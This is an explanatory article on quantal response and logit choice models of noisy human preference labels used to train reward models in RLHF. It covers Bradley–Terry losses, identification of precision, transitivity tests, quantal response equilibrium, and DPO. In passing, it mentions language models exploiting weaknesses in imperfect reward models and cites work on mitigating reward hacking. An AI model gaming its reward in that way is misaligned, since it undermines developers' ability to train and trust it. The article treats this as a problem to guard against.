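# Quantal response models of noisy human preference labels in AI training data

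## Preference labels and the logit choice rule

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgments. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer on a public website, reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. That record is a preference label. Labels are noisy, in that annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Quantal response models describe this kind of noise statistically. They assume that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, but not always, and that mistakes become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

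The word "quantal" comes from older statistical work on responses that fall into separate categories. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, contrasts such responses, like a vote or a choice of occupation, with the quantities of meat and potatoes a household buys, which can vary continuously. A preference label is among the simplest quantal responses because it has two possible values.

Weak preference, careless judgment and differing tastes can all produce the same split in preference labels, but they need different remedies. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 60 of them prefer the first. Everyone may find the first slightly better, with a difference small enough to misjudge. Or the first may be clearly better, but 80 of the annotators clicked at random and only the other 20 read the text. Or 60 people may much prefer the first response and 40 may much prefer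 the second, and nobody made a mistake.

### From labels to a trained model

The training method that uses these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed that a machine could infer its objective from comparisons between behaviours, so that nobody would have to write down a numerical reward. For language models, developers start with a network that has learned to predict text, tune it on good example answers, and then use the labels.

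Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the labelling step with a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from the model Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second. The label used in training records the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not how much better the winner was or how sure the annotator felt.

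Developers ask people for comparisons because they are easier to give than the alternatives. Liu and colleagues point out that writing an ideal answer is slow, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that comparisons are often more reliable than numerical ratings. Developers also use a carefully prompted language model to label comparisons, alone or alongside human annotators, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

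Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They usually start with a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs the score. They then adjust the network until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones that annotators rejected.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against the language model exploiting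 weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. The size of the scores matters as well as their order, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the penalty's weight.

Kaufmann and colleagues list some advantages of learning the reward separately. Developers can test the reward model by itself and use it to score any number of responses that no annotator has seen. The second advantage is also why label noise should be modelled carefully, since a mistake about what the labels mean affects the scores of all those unseen responses. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the labels but keeps the same assumption about how annotators choose.

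### The rule

Suppose response A has value u(A) to the annotator and response B has value u(B). The difference u(A) − u(B) is the utility gap. An annotator who never erred would choose A whenever the gap was positive, however small, which game theorists call a best response. Under a quantal response, the probability of choosing A rises with the gap but never reaches 0 or 1. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, a primer by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), describes this as a change from best responses to "better responses".

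Many curves have this property. The one that dominates both economics and RLHF is the logit choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(A) − u(B)]))

The precision λ sets how strongly choices depend on the utility gap. At λ = 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose A or B. As λ grows without limit, the probability of an error approaches zero. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A over B equal λ times the utility gap, which is an easier form to calculate with.

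When λ = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of choosing the better response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. With no gap, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. Halving the precision λ halves the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. An annotator who chose the better response 90% of the time, at odds of 9 to 1, would then have odds of 3 to 1 and choose it 75% of the time. Halving λ again would lower this to 63%.

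The 90% annotator and the 75% annotator value the same two responses identically, but the second has half the precision λ. The 75% rate alone could equally be explained by full precision and half the gap in value, because the formula depends on λ and the gap only through their product. Separating them requires further assumptions or other data.

Papers also call λ rationality, inverse temperature or β. The name β can cause confusion because the β in DPO is a different parameter, the weight on staying close to the starting model.

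### Errors that ignore the gap

Comparing the logit rule with the tremble model, a rival account of noise, helps show what the logit rule assumes. In the tremble model, a person knows which option is better but picks the worse one at a fixed rate, whether the choice is close or obvious. The table compares a tremble rate of 20% with the logit rule at λ = 1.

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the worse response, logit | Chance of choosing the worse response, tremble |
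|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% |

The two models differ at both ends of the table. For responses of almost equal value, the logit rule predicts a near-even split, while the tremble model still predicts 80/20 in favour of the slightly better one. For a very clear pair, the logit rule predicts almost no errors, while the tremble model still predicts that one label in five will be wrong. Goeree and colleagues treat the lower probability of more serious errors as the defining feature of the quantal approach.

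Whether the logit or the tremble model is more plausible for an annotator probably depends on the source of the error. Someone who reads and weighs both responses will have the most trouble with close pairs, as in the logit model. Someone who hits the wrong key or has stopped reading makes errors unrelated to the responses, which the tremble model fits better. One person can make both kinds of error, and a statistician can combine the models by adding a fixed error rate to the logit curve.

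### Where the curve comes from

The logit formula can be derived from a random utility model, in which a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the option with the highest perceived value.

Suppose an annotator perceives the value of response A as u(A) + e(A)/λ and the value of response B as u(B) + e(B)/λ, where e(A) and e(B) are independent disturbances. Dividing by λ shrinks the disturbances for a more precise annotator, who has a higher λ. Suppose also that each of e(A) and e(B) follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−exp(−x)).

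The annotator chooses A when λu(A) + e(A) is greater than λu(B) + e(B). To shorten the algebra, write a for exp(λu(A)) and b for exp(λu(B)). Then

- the probability that λu(A) + e(A) is at most x is exp(−a·e^(−x)), and its density at x is a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x));
- the probability that λu(B) + e(B) falls below that same x is exp(−b·e^(−x)).

Multiplying the density for A by the probability that B falls short, and adding up over all x, gives

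P(A over B) = ∫ a·e^(−x)·exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)) dx

If the first factor were (a + b) instead of a, the integrand would be another Gumbel density and the integral would equal 1. With a as the first factor, the integral therefore equals a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + b/a), and since b/a equals exp(−λ[u(A) − u(B)]), this is the logit choice rule.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report a justification for Gumbel disturbances that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967, in which an impression of an object results from many small stimuli. The impression follows a normal distribution if it is the average of the stimuli, but for many common kinds of stimulus it follows a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them. This is unlikely to settle how people read chatbot answers, but the choice of distribution may matter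 less than expected, because Hamilton and colleagues also note that models with normal and Gumbel disturbances usually give very similar fits. For pairs, it is enough that the difference between the two disturbances has the logistic distribution, and models in which evidence accumulates until a person decides can lead to the same logistic curve.

Goeree and colleagues say the disturbance can represent either limited rationality in the person choosing or influences on the choice that the observer cannot see, and they call the second view more common in economics. McFadden observes that a single person who draws a fresh set of values for each choice is formally equivalent to a random sample of people with different but fixed values, each asked once. The derivation is therefore the same for one inconsistent annotator as for a crowd of consistent annotators with different tastes, so a good fit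 to pooled labels is not enough by itself to show that the annotators made errors.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the derivation to model RLHF labels. In its setup, each annotator has a personal value for every response and chooses based on that value plus Gumbel noise. Labels therefore vary both because annotators' values differ and because individual choices are noisy, but the reward model is still a single score that developers fit to everyone's pooled labels.

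### A short history

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the underlying idea in 1927 while studying how people compare sensations. He assumed the disturbances were normally distributed. Experiments in this tradition asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense, and their choices tended to follow the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small.

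At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on the ranking of chess players, gave each player a positive strength and set the chance that one beats another to the first player's share of their combined strength, which is the a/(a + b) of the derivation. His work had little influence until the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is now named after them. With the logarithm of strength as the score, the Bradley–Terry model is the logit choice rule for pairs with precision fixed at 1.

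R. Duncan Luce reached the same result from an axiom in 1959. He required that the relative odds of choosing between two options stay the same when other options become available, and showed that choice probabilities must then be proportional to the options' strengths. If payoffs are used as the strengths, Luce's rule fails when a payoff is negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the predictions. Goeree and colleagues point out that replacing each payoff with an exponential, as the logit rule does, fixes both problems.

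Work in economics connected the random utility and axiomatic approaches. McFadden (1972) took up the logit form in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. His later survey states that independent and identically distributed disturbances yield Luce's formula if and only if they follow the distribution in the derivation above, which he calls Weibull but is now usually called Gumbel. The "only if" part applies to choices from sets of more than two options, since other distributions can also yield the formula for pairs.

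*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought quantal response into game theory. In a game, the value of an option depends on what other players do, and they make errors too. McKelvey and Palfrey defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a state in which every player responds quantally to the actual choice probabilities of the others. Goeree and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium condition with two players who each choose between two locations. The second location always pays 0.5. The first pays V minus p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there too, so crowding lowers its value. Suppose V is 5/3 and both players follow Luce's ratio. If each expects the other to choose the first location with probability 2/3, that location is worth 1, and each chooses it with probability 1/1.5, or 2/3, so beliefs match behaviour. No other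 belief would match, so the analyst has to solve for the probability at which the two agree.

When an annotator compares two responses alone, other people's choices don't affect which response the annotator finds better. The label is a quantal choice, with no beliefs about others to match to their behavior and no equilibrium to solve for. The equilibrium part of QRE matters only if one annotator's payoff depends on what others choose, for instance when a platform pays a bonus for agreeing with the majority.

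### The rule inside the training loss

RLHF already uses a quantal response model in the form of the Bradley–Terry assumption. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) call this assumption standard in RLHF, citing work from 2017, and use it to generate their labels by computer. This is a reasonable way to test a training method, but such experiments cannot show whether human annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

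The connection takes only a few lines. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that a reward model gives to two responses. For a label in which A won, the standard training loss is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))]

The expression in the square brackets is the logit choice rule with r in place of u and λ set to 1, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule assigns to the label. If labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Minimising the total loss then means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation of the logit choice rule with precision fixed at 1, which is equivalent to logistic regression on score differences.

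The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the choice probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that analysts fix the constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a raw reward score is not an absolute measure of utility.

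Setting λ to 1 only fixes the unit of measurement for utility if every annotator has the same precision on every pair. If that precision is 3, for example, the fitted score differences are three times as large as the utility gaps. When precision varies, setting λ to 1 becomes a strong claim about people. If a careful annotator with λ = 2 and a hasty one with λ = 0.5 judge a pair whose utility gap is 1, the first chooses the better response 88% of the time and the second 62%, but the loss treats their labels as equally informative.

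The form of the loss also determines the penalty for a label that contradicts the scores. When the reward model scores A above B by 1, a label for B gives a loss of 1.3. When the gap is 4, the same label gives a loss of 4.0, because the logit rule makes an error on such a clear pair very improbable. Under a tremble model with a fixed 20% error rate, the loss would be 1.6 in both cases. Careless labels on easy pairs therefore have a strong influence on a standard reward model, pushing it towards score differences that are too small for the actual difference in quality.

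When many annotators label the same pair, the loss is lowest when the score difference equals the log of the ratio of their votes. If 60 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, that is the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. This estimate is correct if all 100 annotators have a precision of 1 and a true gap of 0.41, but it is much too small for the 20 who saw a large gap if the other 80 clicked at random. If 60 annotators strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, a gap of 0.41 doesn't describe any annotator's preference.

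## Theory: what the model commits to and what labels can identify

With the right utility gap, the logit choice rule can exactly fit any split annotators produce on a single pair. One pair's split, whether 60/40 or 90/10, is therefore not evidence for or against the rule. The rule becomes testable when several pairs share responses, because the gaps then constrain each other. For responses A, B and C, the utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

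### What has to hold across pairs

The assumption that choice probabilities rise with the utility gap has a consequence that researchers can check from labels, even though they don't observe the gaps themselves. Suppose annotators choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Then neither gap is negative, and the gap between A and C, which is their sum, is at least as large as either. Annotators should therefore choose A over C at least as often as they make either of the other two choices. Choice theorists call this property strong stochastic transitivity.

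That argument needs only one score per response and one rising curve, so it works for normal disturbances as well as Gumbel ones. The logit rule implies something more exact. Its log odds are proportional to the gaps, so when gaps add, log odds add and odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If 70% of annotators choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, the odds are 7/3 each time. By the product rule, the odds of choosing A over C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, so 49/58 of annotators, or about 84.5%, should choose A. The table shows what other assumptions imply for the same chain.

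| Assumption | Share choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| Each choice follows some ranking of the three, and rankings vary in any way | 40% or more |
| One score per response, any rising curve | 70% or more |
| Tremble model, 30% error rate | 70% |
| One score per response, normal disturbances | 85.3% |
| Logit choice rule | 84.5% |

The 40% in the first row follows from the other two shares. At most 30% of the rankings put B above A and at most 30% put C above B, so at least 40% put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. The bound is this low because the first row allows annotators to have different tastes. An observed share of 75% for A over C would contradict the product rule but not strong stochastic transitivity. A share of 65% would contradict both, along with every model that has one score per response and one rising curve. Pooling labels from annotators who agree on values but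 differ in precision also breaks the product rule. It preserves strong stochastic transitivity, because the average of several rising curves is another rising curve.

Sampling error makes these tests difficult. With 100 labels on each of the three pairs and shares of 70% on the first two, any share from roughly 72% to 93% on the third is compatible with the product rule at the 95% level. Distinguishing the logit curve from the normal curve is even harder. Even if the two 70% shares were exact, it would take around 8,000 labels on the third pair to separate the logit prediction of 84.5% from the normal prediction of 85.3%. Lopsided pairs distinguish the curves with fewer labels. If the first two shares are 90%, the logit rule implies an error rate of 1.2% on the third pair and normal disturbances imply 0.5%, which about 1,000 labels would separate.

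The number of restrictions grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses form six pairs, but after an analyst fixes one score by convention the logit model has only three free scores, so the labels can contradict it in three independent ways. If 60% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 80% choose C over D, the other three shares follow:

- 77.8% for A over C;
- 90.3% for B over D;
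- 93.3% for A over D.

With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities and n − 1 free scores, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 restrictions. Ten responses give 36 restrictions, three give one, and two give none, so a dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no chains to check.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* restates the product rule as a condition on loops. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each response's score is added once and subtracted once. In the paper's example, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each log odds is log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2 and no set of scores can produce these odds. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these majorities, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. If all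 three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives the three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

A reward model can also miss such a loop because it cannot tell some of the responses apart. The same paper proves that the avoidable part of the training loss is exactly the sum of two terms, one from features that lump different responses together and one from pooled preferences that no single score can reproduce. Richer features shrink the first term but can enlarge the second by exposing more loops. In experiments on the real preference datasets Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

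### Precision and the gap enter only as a product

Even labels that satisfied every restriction would not determine λ. Doubling λ and halving every gap leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, for chains of pairs as well as single pairs. More labels don't help, because the original and rescaled values give every possible dataset the same probability.

Other curves have the same problem. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) write the probability of choosing the first of two options as F((π₁ − π₂)/µ), where π₁ and π₂ are the payoffs, F is the distribution function of the difference in disturbances, and µ is an error parameter whose reciprocal corresponds to λ. Multiplying µ and both payoffs by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged for any F.

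Labels identify ratios of value gaps, provided λ is the same on every pair and the assumed choice curve is correct. If annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and A over C 84.5% of the time, the logit rule implies that the second gap is twice the first, whatever λ is. But these numbers depend on how the analyst defines value. Luce's ratio rule with a power makes choice probabilities proportional to each option's value raised to λ. When the values are unknown and positive, this is the same model as the logit rule, with the logarithms of Luce's values as the logit values. If A is worth twice as much as B under the power rule, it is better by log 2 under the logit rule. The two rules differ only when payoffs are known. Goeree and colleagues report that the power form fits laboratory choices better when payoffs range from several dollars to several hundred.

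Known payoffs also identify λ. If a subject picks the option worth one dollar more 73% of the time, and values money in proportion to its amount, λ is 1 per dollar. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) note in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that maximum likelihood easily recovers λ when payoffs are known. Nobody sets the payoff of a chatbot's answer the way an experimenter can set the payoffs of a game.

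An analyst can instead assume that annotators share a scale. Suppose two people label the same pair many times and agree on how much better one response is. The first chooses the better response 88% of the time and the second 62%. Their log odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first is four times as precise. The absolute levels remain arbitrary, since precisions of 4 and 1 fit as well as 2 and 0.5 if the gap in value between the responses is halved. The ratio should be the same on every pair they both label. If it isn't, either they value the responses differently or at least one of them isn't following the rule with a constant λ.

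Data other than the labels can also fix the scale. An annotator might say how much money they would give up to receive A instead of B, which would express the gap in dollars. Under some models of how people decide, the time they take also carries information about the gap.

A scale factor shared by all labels does little harm in training, because a developer can offset it by adjusting the penalty's weight in reinforcement learning. Differences in λ between topics cause more trouble. Suppose annotators care equally about quality in poems and arithmetic, but judge poems with λ = 0.5 and arithmetic with λ = 2. A reward model trained with λ fixed at 1 learns score differences four times as large for arithmetic as for poems. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model harder on arithmetic prompts, although the annotators never expressed that priority.

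### One label per pair

Many pairs with one label each are a poor substitute for a few pairs with many labels. As Haile and colleagues recount, Steven Berry showed in 1994 that for any distribution of disturbances and any choice probabilities, some set of average utilities reproduces those probabilities. So if each pair in a dataset has its own responses and its own unrestricted utility gap, a logit curve, a normal curve or almost any other rising curve will fit perfectly. With only one label per pair, the analyst doesn't even observe the probabilities that the curve has to match.

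Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each labelled once, and a panel of experts later finds that 800 of the labels picked the better response. At least three accounts predict this:

- annotators tremble at a fixed rate of 20%;
- annotators follow the logit rule and every gap is 1.39;
- annotators follow the logit rule, half the gaps are 0.41 and the other half are so large that errors almost vanish.

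A second, independent label on each pair would distinguish the last account from the other two. Under the first two accounts, the two labels on a pair agree 68% of the time. Under the last, they agree 52% of the time on the close pairs and almost always on the clear ones, which averages to 76%. Distinguishing trembles from equal logit gaps requires comparing three or more responses with each other, since three responses can't all lie 1.39 apart on a single scale.

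A reward model connects pairs with no response in common because the same network scores every response, so analysts can test it against labels held out from training. If it gives some responses an 80% chance of winning and they win only 70% of the time, the error could be in the scores or the curve. Agreement does not show that both are right, because a flexible network can adjust its scores to compensate for a wrong curve. Economists face a similar difficulty. Haile and colleagues observe that empirical work on choice generally relies on variation in the options or their characteristics, together with an assumption about how the disturbances behave as the options change. In reward modelling, the text of the responses provides the variation, and the usual assumption is that λ equals 1 everywhere.

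### Disturbances chosen to fit the data

Berry's result holds the disturbances fixed and lets the utilities vary. Haile and colleagues asked the opposite question about QRE. In a laboratory game the payoffs are known, and the analyst chooses the disturbances. They proved that QRE can then match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has some positive probability. The disturbances for a player's actions need to have mean zero and to meet one of two conditions:

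- they are independent of each other, but may follow different distributions;
- they follow the same distribution, but may depend on each other.

The result does not extend to disturbances that must be both independent and identically distributed, as they are in the logit model.

When one person chooses between two options, a quantal response model can make the worse option the more likely choice, even if the disturbances average zero. Goeree and colleagues give a construction for this case. Suppose response A is worth 1 to an annotator and response B is worth 2, and an analyst wants a model in which the annotator picks A 90% of the time. The analyst can give B no disturbance and give A a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. Nine times out of ten, the annotator perceives A as worth 3 and chooses it over B.

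Disturbances with identical distributions can give the same 90%. For example, suppose B's disturbance is uniform between −10 and 10, and A's equals B's plus 2, minus 20 whenever that sum exceeds 10. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range, but A's is 2 higher than B's in 90% of draws.

If a model of labels allowed disturbances like these, even a 90% majority for A would not show that A was better. Haile and colleagues draw the same conclusion for games with unknown payoffs, where behaviour in a single game would carry no information about the payoffs. They argue that a good fit is evidence only to the extent that the assumptions about disturbances rule out some possible behaviour, though they do not present this as an objection to QRE. They recommend comparing behaviour across related games while limiting how the disturbances can change.

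One of their proposed tests would suit annotators who choose both between two responses and among three. It assumes only that removing a response leaves the disturbances on the others unchanged. Suppose annotators choose C over A 90% of the time and C over B 80% of the time. Then at most 10% of the perceived rankings put A above C and at most 20% put B above C, so C must win at least 70% of three-way choices. The logit rule predicts 73.5%. The 70% minimum also applies to a pool of annotators with different tastes, so a lower share would be evidence against a much wider class of models than the logit rule. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) bases another such test on the cyclic monotonicity inequalities, which hold for any QRE derived from disturbances.

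Goeree and colleagues answered the theorem by placing conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Their regular QRE requires each player's response to satisfy four axioms:

- *Interiority*: every option has a positive probability of being chosen.
- *Continuity*: probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- *Responsiveness*: raising an option's payoff, with the others held fixed, raises its probability.
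- *Monotonicity*: an option with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than an option with a lower one.

Monotonicity excludes both constructions above because it does not let the worse of two options be chosen most of the time. The axioms still allow many curves but rule out a lot of behaviour. Goeree and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which Row wins if the two players' choices match and Column wins if they differ. They raise Row's payoff for one of the two matches from 1 to 9. In a regular QRE, Row must then play the more valuable action at least half the time, and Column must play the matching action between one sixth and one half of the time. Those ranges cover 16.7% of all possible pairs of probabilities. If that payoff is 0 instead, the allowed region overlaps with the first only where both players randomise evenly.

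A QRE is regular if its disturbances are interchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the options leaves their joint distribution the same. They need not be independent. Without interchangeability, ordinary disturbances can break monotonicity when there are three or more options. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, the options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the disturbances are independent and normal, with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option then wins fairly often, while the middle one almost never does. (They report a share near one half for the worst option, but these variances give about 26%.) A response that some readers love and others hate could have a similar advantage when annotators pick the best of several.

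A logit fit to preference labels satisfies all four axioms of regular QRE. The theorem of Haile and colleagues does not apply to it because its disturbances are independent and identically distributed. The theorem would apply if an analyst chose a new error distribution for each pair. When a logit fit is hard to refute, it is usually because the gaps are unknown and the chains are few.

Later work depends less on a particular curve. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues replace the single prediction with a set of allowed outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a functional form. Velez and Brown (2019) warn in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that a QRE built from explicit disturbances may be misspecified for studying monotone behaviour, even when restricted to monotone choices. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) show in *Non-Parametric Identification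 and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that choices across a series of games can identify both the utilities and the error distribution, and they strongly reject the logit curve in their matching pennies data.

### A bonus for agreement

A bonus for agreement turns labelling into a game, because each annotator's payoff then depends on the other annotators' labels. The following example is derived from the logit rule and is not a finding about real annotators.

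Two annotators judge the same pair. Each finds response A better by a gap of 0.5, has λ = 1, and earns a bonus worth b if both choose the same response. If the other annotator chooses A with probability p, choosing A brings an expected bonus of bp and choosing B brings b(1 − p). The bonus therefore adds b(2p − 1) to the advantage of A. In equilibrium both annotators choose A with the same probability p, which satisfies

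p = σ(λ(gap + b(2p − 1)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Without a bonus, p is 0.62. With b = 1, an annotator who expects the other to choose A 62% of the time will choose it 68% of the time. Expecting 68% leads to 70%, and the process settles at about 0.72.

An analyst who knew that the gap was 0.5 but ignored the bonus would estimate λ as about 1.9, nearly twice its true value. With λ fixed at 1, as in reward modelling, the analyst would instead estimate the score gap as 0.94. Either way, labels look more reliable because annotators are predicting each other.

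If the gap is zero, p = 0.5 is always an equilibrium. When one annotator's probability moves slightly away from 0.5, the other's moves λb/2 times as far. These shifts die out when λb is below 2. When λb exceeds 2, they grow, and two more equilibria appear, one on each side of 0.5. At λb = 3, for example, both annotators may choose A 93% of the time or 7% of the time, although the two responses are equally good. A shared habit, such as favouring the longer response, could decide which equilibrium they reach, and the labels would then show a large and consistent preference that neither annotator has.

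### Reward training as density estimation

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show what a reward model learns if the assumption about annotators is right. Suppose an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p*, which assigns more probability to the responses they like, and chooses A over B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). The log odds of choosing A are then log p*(A) − log p*(B), while a reward model predicts log odds of r(A) − r(B). These agree on every pair only if r equals log p* plus a constant. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the standard loss reaches its minimum at this r, given unlimited data in which every pair has some chance of appearing. Training a reward model then amounts to density estimation, which means recovering a probability distribution from data.

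If an annotator follows the logit rule with utility u, their p* is proportional to exp(λu). Higher precision λ makes p* more concentrated, so the scale problem reappears as uncertainty about whether an annotator strongly prefers a few responses or chooses with little noise.

To check the result, Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator whose responses were numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 and a broader one at 2.5. A small network trained on 32,768 simulated comparisons recovered both peaks.

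To recover p*, DPO relies on a different assumption, that annotators judge each response relative to how likely the starting model was to write it. If they follow the plain ratio rule instead, DPO converges to the starting model's probabilities multiplied by p* raised to the power 1/β, where β is DPO's own parameter. Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, the starting model writes A four times as often as B, and annotators choose B over A four times as often as the reverse. With β = 1, the trained model writes each response half the time. The same labels can therefore imply different ideal language models, depending on which rule annotators followed.

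When the assumed choice rule is wrong, the scores also depend on which pairs the developer collected. The loss measures the average divergence between the annotators' choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears. With unlimited data, these weights don't matter if the model can match every pair, but otherwise they determine how it trades off errors across pairs. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and annotators tremble, choosing the worse response 20% of the time on every pair. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fitted score gap between neighbours is 0.97. The model then predicts that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time for neighbours and 87% for A and C, although the true figure is 80% for every pair. With the same annotator behaviour, the fitted gap between neighbours falls to about 0.69 if nearly all the labels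 compare A with C, and rises to about 1.39 if nearly all of them compare neighbours.

Differing tastes can cause a worse failure. In another simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and the dataset doesn't record which. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. For many pairs of temperatures, the pooled choices are close to 50/50, so the model treats strong but opposite preferences as near-indifference.

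Dumoulin and colleagues then moved to text, using language models trained on short or long sentences as simulated annotators. Here the plain ratio rule was unrealistic even for one annotator. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so long sentences have low probabilities. Even the annotator trained on long sentences therefore preferred short ones about 97% of the time, whereas human feedback datasets tend to show a slight preference for longer responses. Dumoulin and colleagues corrected for length and mixed the two annotators' labels, but a model that assumed one annotator again failed to capture their conflicting preferences.

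In the coffee simulation, they fitted a model with two hidden groups, which could separate the two annotators without information on who gave each label. This required knowing the number of groups in advance, and the same approach failed on the text task. They suggest that developers could record an identifier for each annotator, or use characteristics such as age and location where these predict people's preferences.

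## Laboratory experiments where the payoffs are known

In laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, one known utility gap is enough to estimate λ if subjects value money in proportion to its amount, but testing the shape of the curve requires several gaps.

### One game in full

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit version of QRE to several earlier experiments, converting the payoffs to 1982 US cents. One was a matching pennies game run by Jack Ochs, and Turocy (2016) later recalculated its fit in *Doing statistical game theory*. The two players, Row and Column, each choose a first or a second action. Column wins 1.11 cents if the choices differ. Row wins 1.11 cents if both choose the first action and 0.28 cents if both choose the second. The loser gets nothing.

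In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy, each player chooses actions with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two actions. Row chooses the first action half the time because Column wins the same amount either way. Column chooses it one fifth of the time because Row earns four times as much for matching on the first action as on the second. Row's larger prize therefore affects Column's equilibrium behaviour but not Row's.

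Under the logit rule, the larger prize also makes Row more likely to choose the first action. Suppose λ is 1.85, with payoffs in cents, and Column chooses the first action 38.3% of the time. Row can then expect 0.427 cents from the first action and 0.172 from the second. Multiplying the difference of 0.255 by λ gives log odds of 0.47, so Row chooses the first action 61.6% of the time. Given Row's choices, Column can expect 0.258 cents more from the second action, so under the logit rule Column chooses the first action 38.3% of the time, as we assumed. Each player's share is the logit response to the other's, so the two shares form an equilibrium.

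The table gives the share of first actions in each block of plays. The Nash prediction is 50% for Row and 20% for Column throughout.

| Plays | Row, observed | Row, logit fit | Column, observed | Column, logit fit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

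For the first 48 plays, the logit model gets the direction of both departures from Nash right, and in the third block it fits almost exactly. But a tremble model would fit the first block about as well. If both players pick the worse action 38% of the time, Row chooses the first action 62% of the time and Column 38%, which is within half a percentage point of the logit fit. The two models agree because the players' expected payoff gaps between actions are nearly equal at those shares, so the logit rule gives both players nearly the same error rate.

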